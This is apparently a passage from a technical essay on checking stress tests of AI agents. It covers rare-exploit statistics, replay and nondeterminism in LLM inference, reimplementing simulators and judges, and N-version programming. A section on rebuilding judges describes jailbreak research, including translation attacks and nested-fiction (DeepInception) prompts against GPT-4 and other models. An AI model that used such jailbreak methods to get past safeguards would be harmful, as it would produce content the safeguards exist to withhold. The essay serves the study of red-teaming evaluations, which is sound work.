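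The campaign may also contain no example of the mechanism behind the worst losses. Suppose an exploit makes the agent lose 500 units once in 100 million episodes. The campaign would have a 90% chance of missing it, and the firm would meet it about every 100 days. Fitting the other losses more carefully would not help, because they are unrelated to the exploit. The fitted curve can also overestimate losses. If a hand-written rule reliably stops trading at a loss of 80 units, the curve still predicts larger losses, which cannot happen.

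Extrapolating from the fitted curve has no basis when an opponent optimises, because the curve describes how often random episodes reach a given loss. A trader who improves a sequence of moves step by step, like the one who could find a 12-move exploit in 3,600 episodes, does not have to wait for that loss to occur by chance.

The same problem arises when the developer fits a curve to the worst losses from a guided search. Those losses depend on each other, and they reflect the search method and its budget as well as the agent. The developer could repeat the whole search from 500 independent starting points and fit a curve to the largest loss from each run. This would help predict what further repetitions of that search would find, but a different search could find much larger losses.

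### The CLEVER score

Researchers argued over this kind of extrapolation when *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER, a robustness score for image classifiers. The score is meant to estimate how far an attacker must alter an image to change the classifier's answer. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that distance, but a safety guarantee needs a lower bound.

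The lower bound on the image change needed to alter the classifier's answer depends on how steeply the classifier's output can change. Suppose the preferred answer leads another answer by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of change to the image. Closing the gap then takes a change of at least 2/4 = 0.5.

Finding the steepest slope near the image is difficult. Weng and colleagues sampled 1,024 nearby points, recorded the steepest slope among them, and repeated this 500 times. They then fitted an extreme value distribution with a finite upper limit to the 500 maxima, and used that limit as the steepest possible slope.

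A standard test showed that the curve fitted well on nearly all the images. On two of three large networks, at least 96% of the scores were below the size of the changes that attacks had found, as a lower bound must be. On the third, Inception-v3, up to 25% were above it, which means an attack had already succeeded with a smaller change than the supposed minimum. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small, but a score that is too high for up to a quarter of images cannot serve as a guarantee.

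Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample, a case of gradient masking, is an ordinary, vulnerable classifier with an added step that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. Rounding makes the output flat almost everywhere, with jumps where a pixel's rounded value changes. The slopes at randomly sampled points are therefore zero, and CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust, although rounding has barely changed how vulnerable it is.

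CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp, which the theory allows. If the ramps are narrow enough, CLEVER's samples will almost certainly miss them all. He added that computer rounding can similarly flatten slopes without any warning to the user.

Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) offered a partial remedy in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They replace a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing slopes, which handles a rounding step that the tester knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in such cases, but his objection about flat regions that nobody has noticed still stands.

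## How deterministic replay works and what a matching replay proves

Every estimate so far relies on the developer's record of 10 million episodes, so the trading firm needs to know that the record is accurate. The developer says anyone can replay each episode from its logged seed. In a deterministic replay, a tester reruns the recorded trials with every source of variation either fixed or taken from the record, so the results must be the same. A matching replay shows that the developer's software produces the recorded result. Replaying adds no new trials, so replaying all 10 million episodes a hundred times would leave the upper bound on the exploit rate at 3 in 10 million.

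### Why two runs differ

A seed fixes the stream of numbers a random-number generator produces. To resume a run partway through, the tester also needs the position in the stream. If the pricing agent's harness drew all its random numbers from one stream, the firm would have to know how many numbers the earlier episodes had used to replay episode 6,000,000 by itself. Giving each episode its own seed avoids this problem.

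Testers can easily overlook the position in the random stream when they save a state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from a simulated benchmark in which tools sometimes failed at random, then resumed each one five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the stream position, so all five copies restarted the stream at the same wrong place. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position, all 24 states matched the original run.

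A tester should therefore compare a replay with the original run, not just with another replay. Comparing final grades would not have revealed the problem either, because the grade was the same every time. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it does not show whether a model would have acted differently.

Several other things can change between runs:

- The operating system may run a program's parallel threads in a different order.
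- Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.
- A language-model server may process a request together with other requests, and the size of this batch can change the answer.
- A physics engine may adjust its time step to the speed of the computer.
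- Code that reads the clock gets a new value.
- An external tool, such as a database or a website, may return different data.
- The system may have hidden state, which is anything that affects later steps but is missing from the log, such as a list of cancelled logins held in memory.

### Batch size in language models

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature setting of zero, where it always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

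Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt mainly because batch size varies. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, and the number of requests in the group affects how the graphics processor divides long sums among its cores. A busier server therefore adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can decide which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. Users cannot see or control the other requests in the batch. A common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that this is not the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives identical bits.

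The remedy is to use kernels (the small programs that run on the processor) that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a kernel that has to sum over 1,000 earlier tokens can always split them into three groups of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing a group size that keeps all the cores busy. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But these kernels are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with these, which fell to 42 after the company improved one of them.

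vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now have deterministic modes based on this approach. These modes can be expensive. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism can force its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%. Both papers propose cheaper methods. LLM-42 generates text with the fast kernels, then checks it and redoes any part that differs from the reproducible result. CoRun pads batches to a fixed shape, so that the kernels always divide the work in the same way.

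The slowdown has since shrunk further. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep many of the fast kernels but fix the settings that the server would otherwise choose according to the batch. They report 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. They also found that changing only the load on a normal SGLang server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

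A deterministic mode may not work for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four gave identical bits in every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches, even when only the batch changed. They also built their own system with a computer-checked proof of determinism. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the normal modes. They point out that a deterministic system can still compute the wrong answer every time.

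Outputs can also differ for reasons other than batch size. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, got different answers to the same prompt on an Nvidia H100 even though they ran one request at a time. In one case, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead of it. The differences disappeared when they switched off one component of Nvidia's software. Testers who rely on identical outputs should therefore check that outputs match on the hardware and software they use.

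### Driving and robot simulators

Many driving simulators run on game engines, which developers design for speed and smooth play, not for exact repetition. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much repeated runs differed in CARLA. They scripted six scenes at a T-junction and ran each 1,000 times. In scenes with only pedestrians, positions varied by less than a billionth of a millimetre. In a scene where a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of a vehicle's position reached 59 cm.

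Most of this variation came from collisions and heavy load on the computer. When the load was 75% or less and everything after a collision was excluded, the deviation stayed below 1 cm, which Chance and colleagues consider acceptable. They suggest ending each test at the moment of collision. This would work for an oracle that only checks whether the car crashed, but not for one that also scores how bad the crash was.

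Large deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were almost identical and the other three were off by more than 10 cm. A tester who repeated the scene only 100 times would have had a 74% chance of seeing no deviation that large.

A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail with no change to the input or the code. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites another study of driving simulators. In that study, a milder form of flakiness affected 4% to 68% of tests, and a more severe form affected up to 74% in some configurations. Rerunning the tests also changed how many failures the testers found.

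Valle and colleagues developed a way to shorten failing tests in flaky simulators, where the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. The standard method, delta debugging, removes part of the input, runs the test again, and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. Because a single run can give the wrong answer on a flaky simulator, they repeat runs and compare the failures statistically. They tried this on an elevator system whose control software makes random choices, and on a mobile robot in a simulator with unpredictable timing. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they contained fewer steps at which something unrelated could vary. A developer who finds an exploit in a flaky simulator should therefore try to shorten it before giving it to the engineers who will repair it.

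### Recording a run and feeding it back

When software cannot recompute a value exactly, the tester can record it instead. This method, called record-and-replay, has four steps:

1. Draw a boundary around the part of the system that always gives the same output for the same inputs.
2. During the original run, log every value that crosses the boundary from outside, such as clock readings, random numbers, tool results and responses from a hosted model.
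3. During the replay, intercept each request to the outside and return the logged value.
4. Stop with an error if the replay makes a request that the log does not contain.

Thread order is harder to log because it is not a value that the program reads. Chance and colleagues describe how the debugger rr runs all of a program's threads on one processor core and controls their order. This slows programs that normally use many cores.

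For agents built on a hosted language model, replay usually has to take the model's responses from the log. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, recommends also measuring how often the model repeats its recorded action when given the same input. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah's paper does not report this rate for its own system.

A recorded failure can also help developers test a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that logs an agent's model calls, tool calls and routing decisions. A developer can then run some of these steps with new code and take the rest from the log. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock instead orders the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay passes the model's recorded order to the new version of the trading tool, and the test checks that the tool blocks it.

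Chawla and Koul built six such incidents. Their tests failed on all six faulty tools and passed on all six repaired ones. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught 51 of them. A test that took every step from the log caught none, because it never ran the changed code. Of the 141 changes the new tests missed, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, and 31 affected only details that the tests exclude by design. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but some might let through a slightly different one. All six incidents used simulated models, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. Their results show that the method works, but not how many faults it would catch in real systems.

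Before repairing a failure, the developer has to find the step that caused it. Shah's method replays the run up to a given step, then lets the agent continue many times with fresh random choices. Shah takes the cause to be the latest step at which letting the agent decide again still significantly reduces the chance of failure. Shah has tested this only on artificial examples with known causes.

If the pricing agent's developer found a 12-move exploit, replaying the moves against a retrained agent would show whether the retraining had stopped that exact sequence, but not whether a variation still worked. Retrained versions of KataGo beat the attacks they had trained on, then lost to new ones.

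### How closely a replay has to match

Testers can compare a replay with its record at several levels:

- Bits: every recorded number is identical.
- Final state: the run ends with the same database, positions or account balances.
- Verdict: the oracle gives the same result.
- Distribution: single runs may differ, but many reruns produce each result about as often as before, within a margin set in advance.

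This choice can greatly affect the share of runs that count as reproduced. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, music, payments and other tasks. They executed the original agent's code without calling a language model. One method set the random seed once at the start, following the declared settings. The other also reset the random generator before every step. Each run had to match its record in two separate attempts.

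| What had to match | Seed set once | Generator reset at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches in the top row involved login tokens, whose expiry times AppWorld chooses at random. The text of the tokens changed, but the database and the verdict usually did not. One run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown. Resetting the generator at every step worked much better, but Liu and Lu do not claim that the original harness did this, because they could not fully reconstruct that harness.

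Even a match in all three respects can hide a difference that matters later. In one case, the original log showed only the first of the agent's 20 login tokens. Two replays matched the log, but one issued 20 different tokens and the other issued the same token every time. Liu and Lu then extended both replays by logging out the current token and using the first token to create a playlist. This worked in the replay with different tokens but failed in the other, where logging out had cancelled the only token. A tester who wants to continue from a replayed state, for example to try a repair, therefore needs a closer match than one who only wants to confirm the verdict.

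*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared repeated runs on made-up business tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each of 50 data-handling problems three times. All three attempts reached the same decision on 84% of the problems, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case, all three attempts quarantined a record with a negative price, but only one called the tool that alerts a human. The 84% may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a decision in the agent's reply.

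Such percentages depend on the number of attempts. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. The chance that all of this agent's decisions agree is 73% for three attempts and about 43% for eight. The study ran local models eight times per case and hosted ones three times, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

The pricing agent's developer should aim for a replay that matches the original run bit for bit. A tiny rounding difference could change one quote, the counterparty might then respond differently, and the rest of the episode could change as a result. The rounding difference would rarely matter by itself, since the largest recorded loss, 61 units, is far below the limit of 100. If an agent depends on a hosted language model, an exact replay may be impossible without the logged responses, and a fresh run can only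 be expected to match in distribution.

### Auditing a campaign by replay

Suppose the trading firm picks 299 of the 10 million episodes at random and replays them, and they all match. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are wrong. One mismatch in the sample would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 episodes, so this audit supports only rough claims. It can't confirm the 99.9th-percentile loss of 12 units, which depends on the worst 10,000 episodes. If 100,000 records wrongly showed small losses, the true percentile could be far higher. With about 30,000 matching replays, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than 1,000 records are wrong. In the worst case, 11,000 episodes would have lost more than 12 units, making 12 the 99.89th percentile.

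Random checks are almost useless for finding a single exploit that the harness recorded as a pass. A sample of 299 episodes has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of including it. The firm would have to check 9.5 million episodes for a 95% chance of finding it, and all of them to be certain.

Rescoring usually takes much less computation than replaying, but it isn't possible if the log contains only the word "pass". If the log contains every trade, the firm can add up the counterparty's gains in each episode and compare the total with 100, without running the agent or the simulator. It can do this for all 10 million episodes and replay a random sample to check that the logged trades are genuine.

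The developer should not be able to change the log after learning which episodes the firm will check. One safeguard is to give the firm a cryptographic hash of the complete log beforehand. This is a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if the file did. Another is to compute each episode's seed from one master seed and the episode's number, which lets the firm identify and rerun any missing episodes. If the fuzzer used earlier results to choose later inputs, the log also has to contain every input. Otherwise, the firm would have to repeat the whole search to reach a late episode.

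None of this reveals campaigns that the developer left out. A developer who ran 14 campaigns and reported the only clean one could replay that campaign perfectly. The firm can prevent this by choosing the master seed after the developer has frozen the agent, and then supervising the developer's run of the campaign.

### What a report must publish

For an outsider to carry out such an audit, the developer has to provide:

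- the exact versions of the component, harness, oracle and simulator, with a hash of each
- the hardware, drivers, numerical libraries, and thread and batch settings
- the input generator, the seed scenarios, and the rule for computing each episode's random seed
- all logged values from outside the system, including clock readings and tool responses
- the raw result of every trial, including those that crashed, timed out or had to be repeated
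- the level at which replays must match, and the measured match rate against the original run
- every campaign on this version, with its stopping rule

Some logged data is easy to lose. In Khatchadourian's study, the software rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions had changed and left the tool results empty, so nobody could use those logs to check whether the agent's statements agreed with the information it had received.

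The harness should also save the final state before the oracle runs. In AppWorld, running the oracle could redirect a later export to a different database. If Liu and Lu had saved the database changes after the oracle ran, the number of matching runs would have fallen from 68 to 58, even though the replays were the same. They also report runs with unknown results separately instead of counting them as matches or mismatches. Without that separation, a developer could improve the match rate by leaving out replays that never finished.

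### Exploits that depend on exact repetition

A perfect replay repeats any mistake in the simulator or the oracle. It also repeats the same random choices, so it does not show what would happen with different ones. This limit applies to exploits as well as clean results, because a search in a deterministic environment may find a sequence that works only if everything else happens exactly as before.

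Atari games became a standard test for learned agents in the 2010s. The emulator that ran them was deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of joystick moves without responding to the screen. A common remedy is sticky actions, where the emulator has a chance at each step, typically 25%, of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. An agent that responds to the screen can adjust, but a memorised sequence soon stops fitting the game.

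The pricing agent's developer can test an exploit in a similar way by running it with many different market seeds and small random delays. If each of the exploit's 12 moves had a 5% chance of going wrong, the whole sequence would succeed about 54% of the time. If the chance were 25%, it would succeed about 3% of the time.

A fragile exploit can still be profitable. If a trader wins 100 units for each success and loses 2 for each failure, succeeding 3.2% of the time gains about 1.3 units per attempt on average. The developer should therefore report how often an exploit works with fresh seeds and what a failed attempt costs, rather than dismiss it as unreliable.

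### Live reruns

A live rerun repeats the whole campaign with fresh random choices to test whether the conclusion holds, whereas a replay checks that the record is correct. If the pricing agent's episodes were independent, another 10 million without an exploit would lower the upper bound on the exploit rate from 3 to 1.5 in 10 million. If the second campaign did find an exploit, the first record could still be correct, because a campaign can miss a rare exploit by chance.

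The firm can also compare how many episodes in each campaign lost more than 12 units. The first campaign had about 10,000, so the second should usually have between about 9,700 and 10,300. A number well outside this range would suggest that something besides the random choices had changed, such as the simulator's version or the load on the computer.

A guided fuzzer's whole campaign counts as one trial, so the developer would need 59 clean campaigns, each with a new seed, to be 95% confident that the next one has at most a 5% chance of finding an exploit. At 10 million episodes each, that is 590 million episodes. The result would still apply only to that fuzzer and that campaign length.

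Live reruns can also miss failures that appear only sometimes. If a test input fails in 10% of runs, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails in 1% of runs, the tester needs 299. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) warns that such calculations assume independent runs under constant conditions, and may be too optimistic otherwise. For example, 299 runs on one lightly loaded computer might never produce a failure that occurs only under heavy load.

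Results can also change on another machine. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) examined 137 software tests that an earlier study had found flaky. Under two methods, with up to 100 runs each, only 62 of the tests both passed and failed. Of the other 75, 61 passed every time. If the trading firm plans to run the pricing agent on its own servers, it should do at least one live rerun there, under the load it expects.

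## Independent reimplementation of the test and the component

Replays and live reruns both use the developer's own harness, so a mistake in its code affects every run in the same way. Exposing such a mistake requires an independent reimplementation, which is a harness, oracle or component that other people build from the written specification without reusing the original code.

### Four levels of replication

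Checkers can repeat a stress test at four levels, and each level can expose different errors:

| What the checker does | Errors this can expose | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the authors' code | Missing files, undocumented settings, misreported results | Any mistake in the code |
| Runs the same code with new seeds | Lucky or selectively reported results | Any mistake in the code |
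| Rebuilds the oracle or simulator | Wrong scoring, wrong market rules or physics | Mistakes in the specification, inputs the attack never tried |
| Rebuilds the attack | A weak or faulty search, an exploit that works only with the original attack code | Mistakes in an oracle or simulator that both attacks use |

A person can replicate an attack without writing software. A Go expert, for example, learned the cyclic attack and used it to beat a top program by hand, without any of the original code.

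Rebuilding a learned component is harder, because no specification determines its trained weights. If a second team trained a pricing agent by the same recipe, it would get a different agent, perhaps with different exploits. To check the agent the firm may buy, the team should load the same weights into newly written code and compare its quotes with those from the original code. This could reveal, for example, that the original harness gave the agent prices in the wrong units.

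### Comparing two versions step by step

For a simulator and its oracle, the comparison has four steps:

1. A second team writes its version from the specification alone, without seeing the original code or results.
2. Both versions receive the same recorded inputs, including the starting state, the random numbers and every trade.
3. A program compares prices, holdings and balances after each step, and flags the first difference larger than a stated tolerance.
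4. The two teams trace each flagged difference to a bug in one version or an ambiguity in the specification.

Without recorded inputs, two correct simulators would draw different random numbers and produce different episodes, so the teams could compare only averages. When both simulators use the same inputs, the first difference between their episodes is the most useful, since later differences often follow from it.

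The tolerance allows for rounding, but a large tolerance can hide a small error that repeats. If one simulator omits a fee of 0.2 units on each trade, a trade-by-trade comparison with a tolerance of 0.5 units will miss the error every time. After 200 trades the balances will differ by 40 units, so the program should compare running totals as well as single steps.

### The pricing agent's false null result

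The pricing agent's largest recorded loss was 61 units, and replaying that episode gives the same loss every time. Suppose the trading firm hires a second team to rebuild the simulator. The agent pays its counterparty a fee of 0.1 units per contract. The specification requires settling the fee after each trade, before cancelling purchases against sales.

In the episode, the counterparty buys 245 contracts, sells 235, and gains 60 units from price movements. The developer's simulator cancels purchases against sales first, which leaves 10 contracts, and pays the fee on those. The rebuilt simulator pays it on all 480:

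original: 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 61

rebuilt: 60 + 0.1 × 480 = 108

A gain above 100 counts as an exploit, so the developer's null result was false. Neither replays nor new seeds could have revealed this.

The firm can recalculate the fees in all 10 million episodes from the logged trades, provided that the agent's quotes don't depend on the fees it has paid. If this is the only exploit, the 95% bound on the exploit rate rises to 4.7 in 10 million. But a trader could now collect fees deliberately by buying and selling the same contracts repeatedly. A fuzzer that favoured profitable episodes would have been unlikely to develop this strategy, because it earned almost nothing in the original simulator. The developer therefore has to repeat the search with the corrected simulator, not just rescore the old episodes.

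The specification shows which simulator was wrong because it gives an order. The disagreement alone would not have shown this. If the specification had not given an order, the teams would have found an ambiguity, and the firm would have had to ask how the real market settles fees.

### Rerunning published fuzzers

Even rerunning the original code can overturn a published result. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers on fuzzing, then examined the software behind eight of them and could not fully reproduce the claims. They had picked papers whose evaluations caught their attention, so the eight cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

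One of the eight, FuzzJIT, tests the JavaScript engines in web browsers. Its paper reported 16% to 33% more code coverage than an existing fuzzer, Fuzzilli. When Schloegel and colleagues ran both, FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less code than Fuzzilli. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli, but could not confirm it. Conference reviewers had certified FuzzJIT's software as "functional", which evidently does not guarantee that others can reproduce the reported results.

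Another fuzzer, MemLock, looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. On one program, it found the claimed crashes only when its harness lowered the memory limit, a setting missing from the paper. MemLock also reported far more "unique crashes" than the older fuzzer AFL, but when Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes in three programs to their causes, they found that AFL had detected four bugs and MemLock three.

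The evaluation of a third fuzzer, FishFuzz, had a measurement problem that new seeds would not have exposed. It counted coverage of some extra error-checking code as well as the program itself, and only FishFuzz saved inputs for reaching new parts of that extra code. FishFuzz covered 8.44% more of one program than AFL++ when measured this way, but only 1.69% more with standard measurement.

### Rebuilding the judge

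In tests of language models, the choice of judge can make even more difference. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. Their example was a truncated response that seemed to begin giving instructions for building a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The responses they got were mostly empty or incoherent, and the full versions contained no usable information about explosives.

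Souly and colleagues then compared automated judges with people. Five people rated 1,361 responses, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success scored 0.48 higher than the human raters on average. The team's own judge, StrongREJECT, also considers how specific and convincing a response is, and it scored 0.01 higher than the human raters on average.

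Souly and colleagues used StrongREJECT to test 37 jailbreaks on three models, and the scores were usually much lower than those in the original papers. Different models and prompts may explain some of the gap. But the jailbreaks that did most to prevent refusals also tended to make the answers worse, even on a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so judges that only check for refusals would overrate jailbreaks.

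Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) later found an even larger gap for translation attacks in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated 50 harmful requests into four languages, tried them on three models, and kept the best result for each request and model. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted four (2.7%). The researchers also read the 50 responses that a separate scoring program had selected for one model, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

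The judges differed in more than strictness. For DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in nested fictional scenes, a trained classifier counted no successes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 56 of 150. Nguyen and colleagues point out that they would need independent labels for individual responses to know which judge was wrong. As with the two market simulators, the disagreement needs further investigation.

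A replication also has to give the attack the same number of attempts. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses and DeepInception could generate one. When each could generate at most five, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. For that second comparison, the researchers also reduced the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

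### Rebuilding the attack

Researchers who propose a defence often choose and tune the attack used to test it, and a badly tuned attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. To address this for image classifiers, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. When they ran it on published defences, some attacks failed badly on some classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well.

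AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if the classifier withstands all four of its attacks on that image. Combining attacks can expose more failures even when the attacks are equally strong. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 30 of 100 images, with 20 images in common, together they fool it on 40.

AutoAttack became a standard test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to score more than 120 defences. The leaderboard also shows the best known estimate of each defence's accuracy under attack, because another attack may lower the figure. AutoAttack consists of four fixed attacks, so a good score does not replace an adaptive attack designed for the defence being tested.

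In *Jailbreak Foundry*, the largest recent reimplementation of attacks on language models, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read papers describing 30 jailbreaks and write new code for each, with the original code as a reference for 22. They then tested each attack in conditions as close as possible to those in its paper. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Individual rates ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, and the typical gap, regardless of direction, was 5.7 points.

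The average looks better than it should, because Fang and colleagues made an extra round of repairs only when a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate. The repairs reduced the mean shortfall for these six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates. Attacks that beat their published rates did not get this extra review, though a mistake can also raise a success rate. The attack that gained 20 points, for example, retried more persistently than the original.

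Adjusting a reimplementation until it matches the published figure can reproduce the original's errors. If the firm's second team had kept adjusting its simulator until the largest loss was 61, it would probably have copied the developer's fee error. The teams should therefore settle each disagreement by consulting the specification, regardless of which result they expected.

To measure how much a paper leaves out, Fang and colleagues also had the agents rebuild five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% reported in the papers. For one attack, the code added 48.6 percentage points. A rebuilt attack that fails is therefore weak evidence against the original result if the builders had only a paper to work from. They should first show that their version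 succeeds on a system with a known weakness.

### Why separately written versions fail together

Two teams can also make the same mistake. In N-version programming, a system runs several separately written versions of a program and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested one of its assumptions, that the versions fail independently. If they do, the chance that two fail together is the product of their failure rates, so two versions that each fail in 7 of 10,000 cases would fail together in about 1 of 2 million.

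Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. They were given a function for comparing numbers with limited precision, so that rounding differences would not look like failures. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its 241 yes-or-no outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

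The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct in more than 99.9% of the tests. But several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some tests eight failed.

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Let θ be the share of all possible versions that fail on a given input. Then

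chance that two versions both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose half of all programmers misread a rule that matters for one input in 1,000, and nobody gets the other inputs wrong. A version then fails on average on 5 inputs in 10,000. Two versions fail together on average on 2.5 inputs in 10,000, which is 1,000 times as often as independence predicts.

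### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process that isolates the teams and requires their work to differ. The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few, and said their own study of six versions had found almost no identical faults.

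In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their only conclusion was that their data rejected independence of failures for this program at the 99% confidence level. Their versions failed on average in 0.07% of cases, so the critics had little basis for calling them poor. The six-version study had counted identical faults but not tested whether failures coincided, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 versions, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected independence.

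Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. Their critics had no data showing that a stricter process would make failures independent, though it might reduce shared failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

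One of the critics' objections is that Knight and Leveson counted a shared failure whenever two versions were wrong on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed. This matters more for comparing versions than for voting, because a comparison misses an error only when both versions give the same wrong answer. If two market simulators give different wrong answers, the comparison still flags the episode. The number of shared failures may therefore overstate how many errors a comparison would miss.

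### Shared specifications, libraries and coding assistants

AI coding agents make a second implementation easy to produce, but their implementations tend to share mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, while about 115 joint failures would be expected if they failed independently.

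Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Other shared failures occurred because the specification left open which of two methods to use for measuring an angle. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with the supplied comparison function they gave different answers near the threshold.

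Using different tools or languages did not reliably prevent two versions from failing on the same inputs. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both versions had faults, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the versions came from different coding tools.

Taking the majority answer of three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very poor version caused more than half of all individual failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173, so the improvement over a typical version was smaller than the drop from 387 to 131. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, also reports earlier findings that diverse versions improve fault tolerance even when some of their failures coincide.

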